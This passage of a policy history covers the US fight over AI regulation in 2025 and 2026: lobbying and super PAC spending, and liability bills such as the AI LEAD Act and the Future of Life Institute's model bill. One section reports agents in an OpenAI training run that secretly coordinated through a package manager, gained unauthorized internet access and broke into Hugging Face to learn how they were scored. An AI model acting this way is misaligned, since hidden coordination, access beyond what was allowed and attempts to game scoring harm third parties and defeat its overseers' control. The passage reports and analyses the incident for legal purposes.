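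Those terms would have displaced laws like SB 53 and ruled out state penalties for enabling misuse, which opponents of SB 1047 had called unfair. Child-safety groups had been among the most useful allies against the first moratorium, but the framework left many child-protection laws alone, so these groups had less reason to keep fighting alongside those worried about catastrophe.

### Lobbying in Washington

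AI companies had only recently started lobbying in their own names. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz registered to lobby for the first time in 2023 and reported spending $120,000 in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Anthropic, also new to lobbying that year, reported at least $50,000.

Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million. Each figure was a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The headline's $7.5 million comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.8 million. Older technology companies still spend more. Google regularly reports over $3 million a quarter, and Apple reported $3.1 million,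 according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

These totals do not measure opposition to safety laws, because companies must list the subjects they lobbied on but not what they asked for, and many of the subjects have little to do with safety. Anthropic's filing included chip export controls and data centers' electricity costs, and OpenAI's included copyright as well as safety oversight. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

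Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, outspent OpenAI. AI companies had also failed, despite their spending, to persuade Congress to ban state regulation, according to a Financial Times report cited in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

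### The safety groups' donors and OpenAI's subpoenas

Some safety groups also have very rich donors. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015. Other groups are much smaller, and the Center for AI Policy closed for lack of money.

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to try to find out who was funding its critics. Musk had sued the company over its plan to give its for-profit business more independence from the nonprofit that controlled it, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block it. OpenAI then subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

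In August 2025, while the California legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored the bill. Calvin, who had also worked on SB 1047, said that OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its litigation with Elon Musk to intimidate critics of its position on SB 53.

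Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by supporting Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding the groups and that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project both said they had no money from him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

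OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, since secret funding from its opponent could have been relevant to the case, but it could have learned about that from a list of donors. Encode's correspondence about SB 53 was much less relevant to the lawsuit, and a group that expects a company to demand its messages may hesitate to talk to legislators or whistleblowers. The subpoenas did not keep SB 53 from becoming law.

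### Two super PAC networks

In August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns for a single federal framework in place of stricter state laws. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on federal elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress thought the group was a response to Anthropic's support for state legislation.

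Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a required filing with the Federal Election Commission, shows that the group received $50.3 million in 2025. Half came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz through the firm they founded, Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000, and nearly all the rest was bank interest.

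The group publicized larger numbers. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that the group raised more than $125 million in 2025 and started 2026 with more than $70 million in the bank, but the filing shows $39.3 million. The higher figures presumably included pledges, and not every donor paid. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026, but Brockman later backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

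Supporters of regulation set up a rival election-funding network, Public First. Its co-founder, Brad Carson, directs both the network and a lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Transformer reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. The super PACs therefore needed other donors for their campaigns. *Public First*, a page in Transformer's campaign finance tracker, lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than $2 million from other Anthropic employees.

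By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic, but a source told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). If Axios is right, most of the money came from donors the public cannot identify, which is awkward for a movement that asks companies to be transparent.

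The industry's network also includes a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, whose donors are undisclosed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group says this violated disclosure rules.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
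|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million, not for federal elections |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, from official filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total midterm spending, as the press reported it | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by the group's own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race, from official filings | $8.2 million against him | $15.0 million for him |
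| Congressional candidates backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The figures from official filings come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and the Transformer tracker, mainly its *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. These figures exclude state races, ads about issues rather than candidates, and gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million that Public First gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's run for Congress, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. These omissions probably explain much of the gap between the filings and the reported totals.

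A committee backed by Meta also spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for state offices in Texas (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by Trump's adviser David Sacks, planned to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). None of these groups spent nearly as much as Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the elections, or the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $166 million.

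### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran in 2026 for an open Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future made him its first major target, and Public First spent more on him than on all its other federal candidates combined. He lost the June Democratic primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who led 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted (Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026)).

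Bores, the author of an AI safety law, lost to Lasher by about four points after $8 million in attacks. Bores's allies outspent his attackers by almost two to one. Lasher had been the favorite, with $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the endorsement of the retiring congressman. The attacks could have changed a result that close, but so could many other things.

The industry did not get a friendlier congressman either. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and told both networks, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

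The main audience may have been other politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that each side wanted to send them a message. Leading the Future was warning that it would target legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to defend those legislators. Some state legislators may have dropped bills after watching the race, but filings and election results would not show that.

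### What the money bought

Leading the Future's candidates won much more often than Public First's, mostly because it supported many who were already likely to win. It kept most of its money for such candidates, and several of its riskier choices lost, according to a WIRED report summarized in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

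The biggest exception was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's network spent $5.2 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Both ran as Democrats in the same favorable year, so their victories don't show that voters wanted frontier safety laws.

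The results are even harder to interpret because most of the ads avoided the subject of AI, so voters who responded to them were not expressing an opinion about state AI laws. Leading the Future praised Republicans for having Trump's endorsement, and both networks ran generic ads about jobs or standing up to drug companies.

AI seems to have become more important to voters during the year, but the evidence is mixed. Around the time of the New York primary, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues, though its importance had grown the fastest. In a November exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their choice. The exit poll question included data centers, which had caused local fights over electricity and land, so the two results are not directly comparable.

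Candidates may not do what a donor wants even after the donor helps them win. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat the group helped elect to the House, called for federal guardrails.

Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the donations would "certainly have an effect" on how members of Congress vote. He may be right, but the members elected in November had not yet taken office.

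Money is usually more effective at stopping a bill than at passing one, because 41 senators can block most legislation. After the elections, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned safety advocates that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". But his group's main goal, a federal law that overrides state laws, usually needs 60 votes too. As long as neither side has 60 votes, states can keep writing their own laws.

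## 2025 and 2026: bills to widen or limit developers' liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put licensing first and lawsuits second in their 2023 framework. On September 30, 2025, Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill almost entirely about lawsuits that he wrote with Richard Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would class AI systems as products and let people sue the developers in federal court when a system harms them.

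Other legislators instead proposed protecting companies from lawsuits if they took certain precautions. Neither side has changed federal law, but the question of liability became urgent in 2026, when AI agents began breaking into other organizations' computers.

### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker if a toy car breaks and injures their child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

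The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists twelve endorsers of the bill, most of them children's safety or victims' rights groups. Adam Billen, vice president of public policy at Encode, an endorser that also co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, said Congress had made a mistake by shielding social media companies from lawsuits and should not repeat it with AI. Another endorser, the American Association for Justice, represents trial lawyers, who would gain from more lawsuits.

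The summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists the bill's four grounds for suing a developer: a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, and a product that is unreasonably dangerous or defective. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces these grounds partly to a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators.

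The toy car comparison fits some of these grounds better than others. A car with a cracked axle differs from what its maker intended, and the maker is liable however careful the factory was. But if a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, there is usually nothing wrong with his copy in particular. His parents would have to show that the design was defective, which normally requires showing that a reasonable alternative was available. That requirement led Weil to expect little from product liability. The bill also refers to a developer's "failure to exercise reasonable care", a phrase quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which argued that the bill would set American AI back. But the fourth ground might let the parents avoid arguing about carelessness, so the bill probably goes somewhat beyond negligence.

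A business that only uses an AI system would normally be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the victim can collect from the business, which can then try to recover the money from the developer. This helps victims when the developer cannot pay, but a small clinic could owe damages for a diagnostic tool made by a start-up that has gone bankrupt.

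Plaintiffs would also have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and contracts could not waive their rights. States could pass stronger laws. A foreign developer would have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers before it could offer a system there. The act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier.

The bill defines an AI system much more broadly than the frontier bills do, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. The definition covers software that helps make predictions or decisions using "statistical or symbolic models", so a three-person company selling a program that ranks loan applicants could face the same claims as OpenAI. Critics could fairly say that the bill would burden small start-ups, a complaint that Chamber of Progress and its allies wrongly made about SB 1047.

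Under the AI LEAD Act, the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Some plaintiffs are already suing under existing law. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a case in which a woman sued xAI because its chatbot had altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She claimed strict liability for defective design, defective manufacture and failure to warn, and also negligence. If courts accept such claims, the AI LEAD Act's main effects would be to make the rules uniform and open the federal courts to these suits.

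### Rhode Island and the Blackburn draft

A 2025 bill in Rhode Island came closer to strict liability in Weil's sense. It would have made developers liable for injuries to people who were not using their models, if the model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it. If a model told to make money for its user had emptied a stranger's bank account, the stranger could have sued the developer without having to find a mistake in how it built the model. The bill did not pass that year.

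In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium on state laws, released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. The nearly 300-page draft also covers copyright, data centers and political bias. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft's liability rules as much like those of the AI LEAD Act, with claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. Victims could recover for financial loss, damaged reputation and psychological anguish as well as physical injury. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to show that a better design existed.

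The draft combined these claims with rules that would apply before any harm occurred. A developer of advanced AI that refused to take part in federal safety evaluations could be fined at least $1 million a day. SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is also $1 million. The draft would also repeal Section 230, which shields websites from liability, two years after enactment.

Blackburn's draft would have left much of state law in place, although she presented it as a single federal rulebook. A general clause preserved common law, including ordinary negligence, and some parts allowed states to go further than the federal rules.

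### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill that any state could adopt. In 2023 the institute asked for strict liability for all harm from general-purpose AI. The model bill is narrower, because a plaintiff would still have to show that the model was defective under the state's existing product liability law. It would mainly remove several defenses and specify what courts should look for.

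The bill would count a frontier model as a product even if the company delivered it as an online service, which would settle the old argument over whether software is a product. A company could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill would also treat a harmful output as the product of the model whether or not anyone foresaw it. This would help plaintiffs with a problem Weil could not solve, that of how specifically a developer must have foreseen the harm.

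In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider three things:

- Control: whether a person could understand what the model was doing and stop it in time. A shutdown button would count for little if nobody could realistically use it.
- Precautions: how well the developer protected the model's weights, limited access, guarded against misuse and watched for problems after release.
- Testing: whether independent and competent people had tested the model before release, with enough time and access, and whether the developer repeated the tests after major changes.

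These factors resemble the test for reasonable care in a negligence case, so a careful developer would have a decent chance of winning. But following common practice or a government regulation would not be enough on its own. The bill is stricter on this point than SB 1047, which directed courts to compare a developer with its peers.

Developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a company could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. These rules would partly address the worry that lawyers will tell safety teams not to write anything down. A company would look careless if it avoided testing, and worse if it lost its records. But a memo predicting the accident would still help the plaintiff, so companies would still have some incentive not to write one.

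The bill gives little protection to developers who publish their models' weights. The original developer can escape liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, and neither does any change that the developer should have known the release would make possible. If a criminal spent a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards, the original developer would usually remain liable. SB 1047's definition of a derivative model may not have covered this case.

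A victim could sue the developer, a distributor or a business using the model, and collect full damages from any one of them whose conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's liability under the act would be void. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) gives an example of such terms from a large AI provider, which updated its contract to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

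The definition of "frontier" is broader than the name suggests. A model qualifies if it can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death, severe psychological harm or similar damage without meaningful human control. There is no minimum computing power for the model itself. A small company's companion chatbot could therefore qualify, though some legislators might think the bill covers only the largest developers.

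### Immunity in return for safety measures

Haykel, in a classification for Americans for Responsible Innovation, labels all of these bills "sticks". Other bills offered a "carrot" by giving developers immunity in exchange for precautions or disclosure.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed one such trade in 2025. Her RISE Act would protect a developer from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, uses its product at work and the product makes an error. If a diagnostic tool missed a tumor, the patient could sue the doctor but not the company that built the tool. In return, the developer would have to publish and maintain documents on the product's training data, limitations and known ways of failing. PYMNTS contrasted the bill with the moratorium then before Congress, which would have blocked far more state rules without requiring anything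 of developers in return.

A developer would lose the immunity for reckless conduct, and the text on Congress.wiki would still allow state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work. Making the doctor responsible also makes some sense, since she is trained to question a wrong answer and usually carries malpractice insurance, but she cannot retrain the model. Haykel points out that liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that for AI this is often the developer, who controls the design, the data and the safeguards.

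California's SB 813 offered a broader trade. Under the May 2025 version, the attorney general could approve private organizations to certify AI developers. A developer that volunteered for an audit and passed would get an affirmative defense in California lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Such a defense can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are true.

Haykel raised several objections. The certifiers would need paying customers, so they might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could shut down a bad certifier, but his office might not know enough to recognize one. An audit could be out of date within weeks. Because the scheme was voluntary, the most dangerous companies could ignore it. His example of a premature promise was Operator, the OpenAI agent that bought the eggs after the company had judged its safeguards good enough for a limited release. A certificate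 might have protected OpenAI from the reporter's claim.

California passed SB 813 in September 2026 without the liability defense, which would have protected companies in court. Kalkar and colleagues write that under the final law, an evaluator can win state recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Companies have no duty to hire an evaluator. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Dropping the defense removed the most dangerous part of SB 813, but it also removed most of developers' reason to take part.

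In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that was more generous to developers. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A merely careless company that had published the reports would have faced no liability for the disasters that Weil most wanted companies to worry about, though it might still have had to pay for smaller accidents. Anthropic opposed the bill, and the state adopted the audit law, SB 315, instead.

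None of these bills would create Haykel's net, a no-fault fund for victims.

### Europe

The European Union also considered two approaches to liability and dropped one, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022 for negligence cases. The directive would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's breach of a relevant duty caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

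The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it covers products placed on the European market from December 9, 2026, expressly including software and AI. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the victim shows that this is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Judges can also order a company to disclose evidence.

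Haykel had suggested a similar rule for the United States, under which a victim who showed that an agent had departed from accepted safety methods could shift the burden of proof to the developer. No such shift appears in the official summary of the AI LEAD Act, the main American bill. The European rule therefore makes proof easier for victims than the American bill does. But the European rule compensates only natural persons, so if an AI agent damaged a company's computers, the company would have to rely on other law.

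### The agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a panel reported in Keith (2026), in *Panel*, Soham Mehta, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, described how the attack began. During a training run between May and July, the agents shared information by using a software package manager as a message board. They then gained unauthorized access to the internet and went to Hugging Face for information about how OpenAI was scoring their work.

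Mehta said that Hugging Face repelled the attack. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, and called this the most severe activity of its kind that it had found in its models. OpenAI attributed the behavior mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

In May, hundreds of malicious packages hit the software registry RubyGems, which temporarily had to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later blamed a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents targeted an Australian government website that held health information, and reports described attempts on the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said it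 had notified dozens of third parties. In October, Anthropic disclosed a breach involving its own models.

Two lawsuits followed. In one, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI responded by citing its technical report on the attack, its decision to slow development, and a model it had withheld. These steps may reduce future risk, but they are little evidence of whether its precautions in July were adequate.

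Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Among other things, he asked a court to stop the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If he won, a judge rather than Congress would be requiring OpenAI to get something close to a license.

### What Hugging Face could claim today

Hugging Face could not sue the AI agents. Under general principles of agency law, a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it, so OpenAI could not blame its software as if it were a disobedient employee. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the panel that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

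The obvious claim would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which lets a victim sue after losing at least $5,000. But the law generally requires someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. OpenAI could answer that no employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers or knew they were doing so.

Negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and as a result caused a loss that the law recognizes. The panel said the most important facts would be whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment properly, how it monitored the agents, and how quickly it acted once it knew. OpenAI could argue that its precautions matched those of other developers. It could also argue that Hugging Face's loss was purely financial. Courts often refuse compensation in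 negligence cases when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

A product liability claim would face another problem, because these rules developed around things that companies sell or distribute, and OpenAI mainly blamed a model it had never released.

OpenAI might also argue that its victims were partly at fault. It has said that in some of the intrusions its agents used credentials they had found exposed. If a company had left its own passwords in public view, a court might agree, and the amount the company could recover would depend on the state. By Haykel's count, four states and the District of Columbia deny all compensation to a plaintiff who is 1 percent responsible. Twelve states reduce the award in proportion to the plaintiff's fault. Of the 33 that use a cutoff, ten bar plaintiffs who are at least 50 percent at fault and 23 bar those who are at least 51 percent at fault. A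 company that was 20 percent responsible for a $10 million loss could recover $8 million in most states but nothing in Virginia.

### Hawley, Murphy and Trahan respond

Hawley began arguing for a new law before the Florida suit reached a judge. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he said that AI agents were products and that "if you break it, you pay for it" should apply to the companies behind them, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported. He objected to executives who claimed that their products might be out of control and then asked for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the regulations. He also said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. One practical advantage of liability for advocates is that a senator can support it without taking a view on that question.

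The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, it would extend parts of the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". The extension would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block violations. Murphy said the heads of large AI companies could go to prison.

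The recklessness rule needs careful drafting. Read literally, that description treats the agent as the reckless party, but recklessness is usually a state of mind, which a court cannot easily attribute to software. Hawley had earlier written that users would be liable for deploying agents "in a reckless way", and a court could decide whether a user had been reckless.

In a case like the Hugging Face attack, the bill would remove OpenAI's best defense, that nobody there intended a break-in. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents. As their developer, it would probably struggle to deny having reason to know they could hack, since frontier companies routinely test for that ability. The case would then depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable.

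Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the hearing that agents now act too quickly and too often for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A developer such as OpenAI could argue in its defense that it had used the best monitoring available. A prosecutor could reply that a company unable to supervise its agents should have cut them off from the internet more securely.

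Developers should not be criminally liable just because they lose an argument about whether their monitoring was adequate. The panelists warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something illegal. Recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, is a familiar basis for punishment, but it is harder to justify imprisoning a manager who only should have known of the risk. As MeriTalk describes it, the rule for developers could apply to such a manager.

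Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act on October 7. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reported that a House Democrat's draft released the same day was meant to help people harmed by AI systems win damages.

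Hugging Face was a third party because it had not been using the model that attacked it. Such a company can already allege negligence, so how much the draft would help it would depend on which obstacle Congress removed. If a clause only confirmed that developers owe third parties a duty of care, Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. A strict liability clause would remove that requirement, and OpenAI could then dispute only what its agents did and how much damage resulted.

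The table compares the main routes for an attack like this one.

| Law or proposal | Who could sue | What they would have to prove | What OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law today | Hugging Face, for losses of $5,000 or more | Intentional or knowing access without permission | Nobody at the company intended or knew of it |
| Negligence today | Hugging Face | A duty, careless precautions, and a recoverable loss that they caused | Its precautions were reasonable, or the loss was purely financial |
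| AI LEAD Act | Attorneys general and individuals; a company's right is less clear | A defect, a missing warning or a broken promise that caused harm | No reasonable alternative design existed |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Hugging Face, under state law | A defect, judged partly by controls, precautions and testing | It never released the model |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Attorneys general, and Hugging Face if the bill extends its present right to sue | Recklessness as an operator, or missing safeguards as a developer with reason to know of the danger | Its safeguards were reasonable |

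The AI LEAD Act's summary describes harm to "business or consumer" but lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as plaintiffs. Hugging Face might therefore have to persuade an attorney general to sue. The Act could, however, apply to the July attack, because it covers harm that occurred before it became law. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply to the attack, and the Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was legal at the time.

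Hugging Face would have had the simplest case under Rhode Island's proposal, because hacking is a crime when a human does it and Hugging Face was not using the model. It would mainly have had to prove that OpenAI's agents did the hacking and that its own losses counted as an injury.

### The Trump administration's case for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wanted to hold developers financially responsible under existing liability law, which they argued would work better than new regulation, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand.

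The position suited an administration that had repeatedly rejected AI regulation for fear of slowing the industry. Existing law does not require a company to get permission before releasing a model, and relying on it needs no votes in Congress. The position also gave officials a response to the Hugging Face attack, after which doing nothing would have been hard to defend.

Conservatives and libertarians had made the case before. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal statute that combines transparency for frontier developers with a role for the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Ball proposed to clarify the common law before relying on it. The draft also included a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state AI rules.

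On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. This demand is difficult to enforce without a stated penalty. The clearest reporting duties for frontier developers were in state laws such as SB 53, which the White House had asked Congress to override.

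The larger difficulty is that lawyers disagree about what existing law requires. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland it was "unsettled" whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, and equally unclear whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, and legal experts doubted that federal cybersecurity and product liability laws were strong enough.

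At the congressional panel, speakers were unsure what would happen if several parties had modified an open model, or if a user had deliberately told an agent to break the law. S. 5051, which would let people use AI agents as their representatives on online platforms, leaves a similar gap. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the bill does not resolve when an agent's actions legally bind its user.

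Courts could fill these gaps, but slowly. They have already allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed, and a few decisions on rogue agents would make developers' liability much clearer. Existing law is a reasonable way to compensate Hugging Face, but using it as the main safeguard against a much larger attack means relying on companies to fear judgments that no court has yet issued.

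The administration's policy was also inconsistent. Most tort law is state law, and the White House's March framework would have stopped states from penalizing developers for some crimes that other people committed with the developers' models. If courts read "penalizing" to include damages, Congress would weaken the liability that Bessent and Sacks had praised by enacting the framework.

### How much of Weil's plan is in the bills

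Weil wanted strict liability for dangerous AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened. Legislators have taken up only strict liability, usually in a weaker form.

Rhode Island's bill came closest to strict liability, because a victim would not have had to prove a defect or carelessness. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft allow some claims without proof of carelessness, but only over defective or unreasonably dangerous products. The European directive also requires a defect, though it makes one easier to prove. Hawley and Murphy chose standards based on the company's conduct, namely recklessness and reasonable safeguards. Senate negotiators also chose a conduct standard, putting a duty of care in their draft federal safety law.

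Neither the AI LEAD Act's summary nor the Future of Life Institute's model bill includes compulsory insurance, although the institute could have added it without affecting the rest of its bill. The October panel discussed an insurance scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear plants. Weil objects to that law's cap on what operators owe, but insurers are unlikely to write unlimited policies, so a legislature that wanted compulsory coverage might have to cap the insured amount. It could still hold developers liable for damages above that cap.

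Neither text would charge companies for risks too large to insure. The Hugging Face attack illustrates this gap because it resembled the small, revealing failures on which Weil's plan depends. Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million and a jury thought the conduct behind the attack had created a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Under ordinary compensation, OpenAI would owe $5 million. Weil's approach would add at least $10 million for the disaster that did not happen, and more if attacks of this kind usually go undetected.

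The rule "if you break it, you pay for it" is easy to explain to voters, and it covers the $5 million. No one in Congress has publicly sponsored a bill to collect the other $10 million. Such a bill would require jurors to quantify a catastrophe that experts cannot agree about, and companies would have a much stronger reason to fight it.

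## Summer to December 2026: the dispute over a federal safety law

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development without creating a new federal body to write rules. It preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). By the autumn, members of both parties had drafted bills that would have placed much greater demands on developers. Most would have required outside audits, and several would have let the government block a model's release.

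### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

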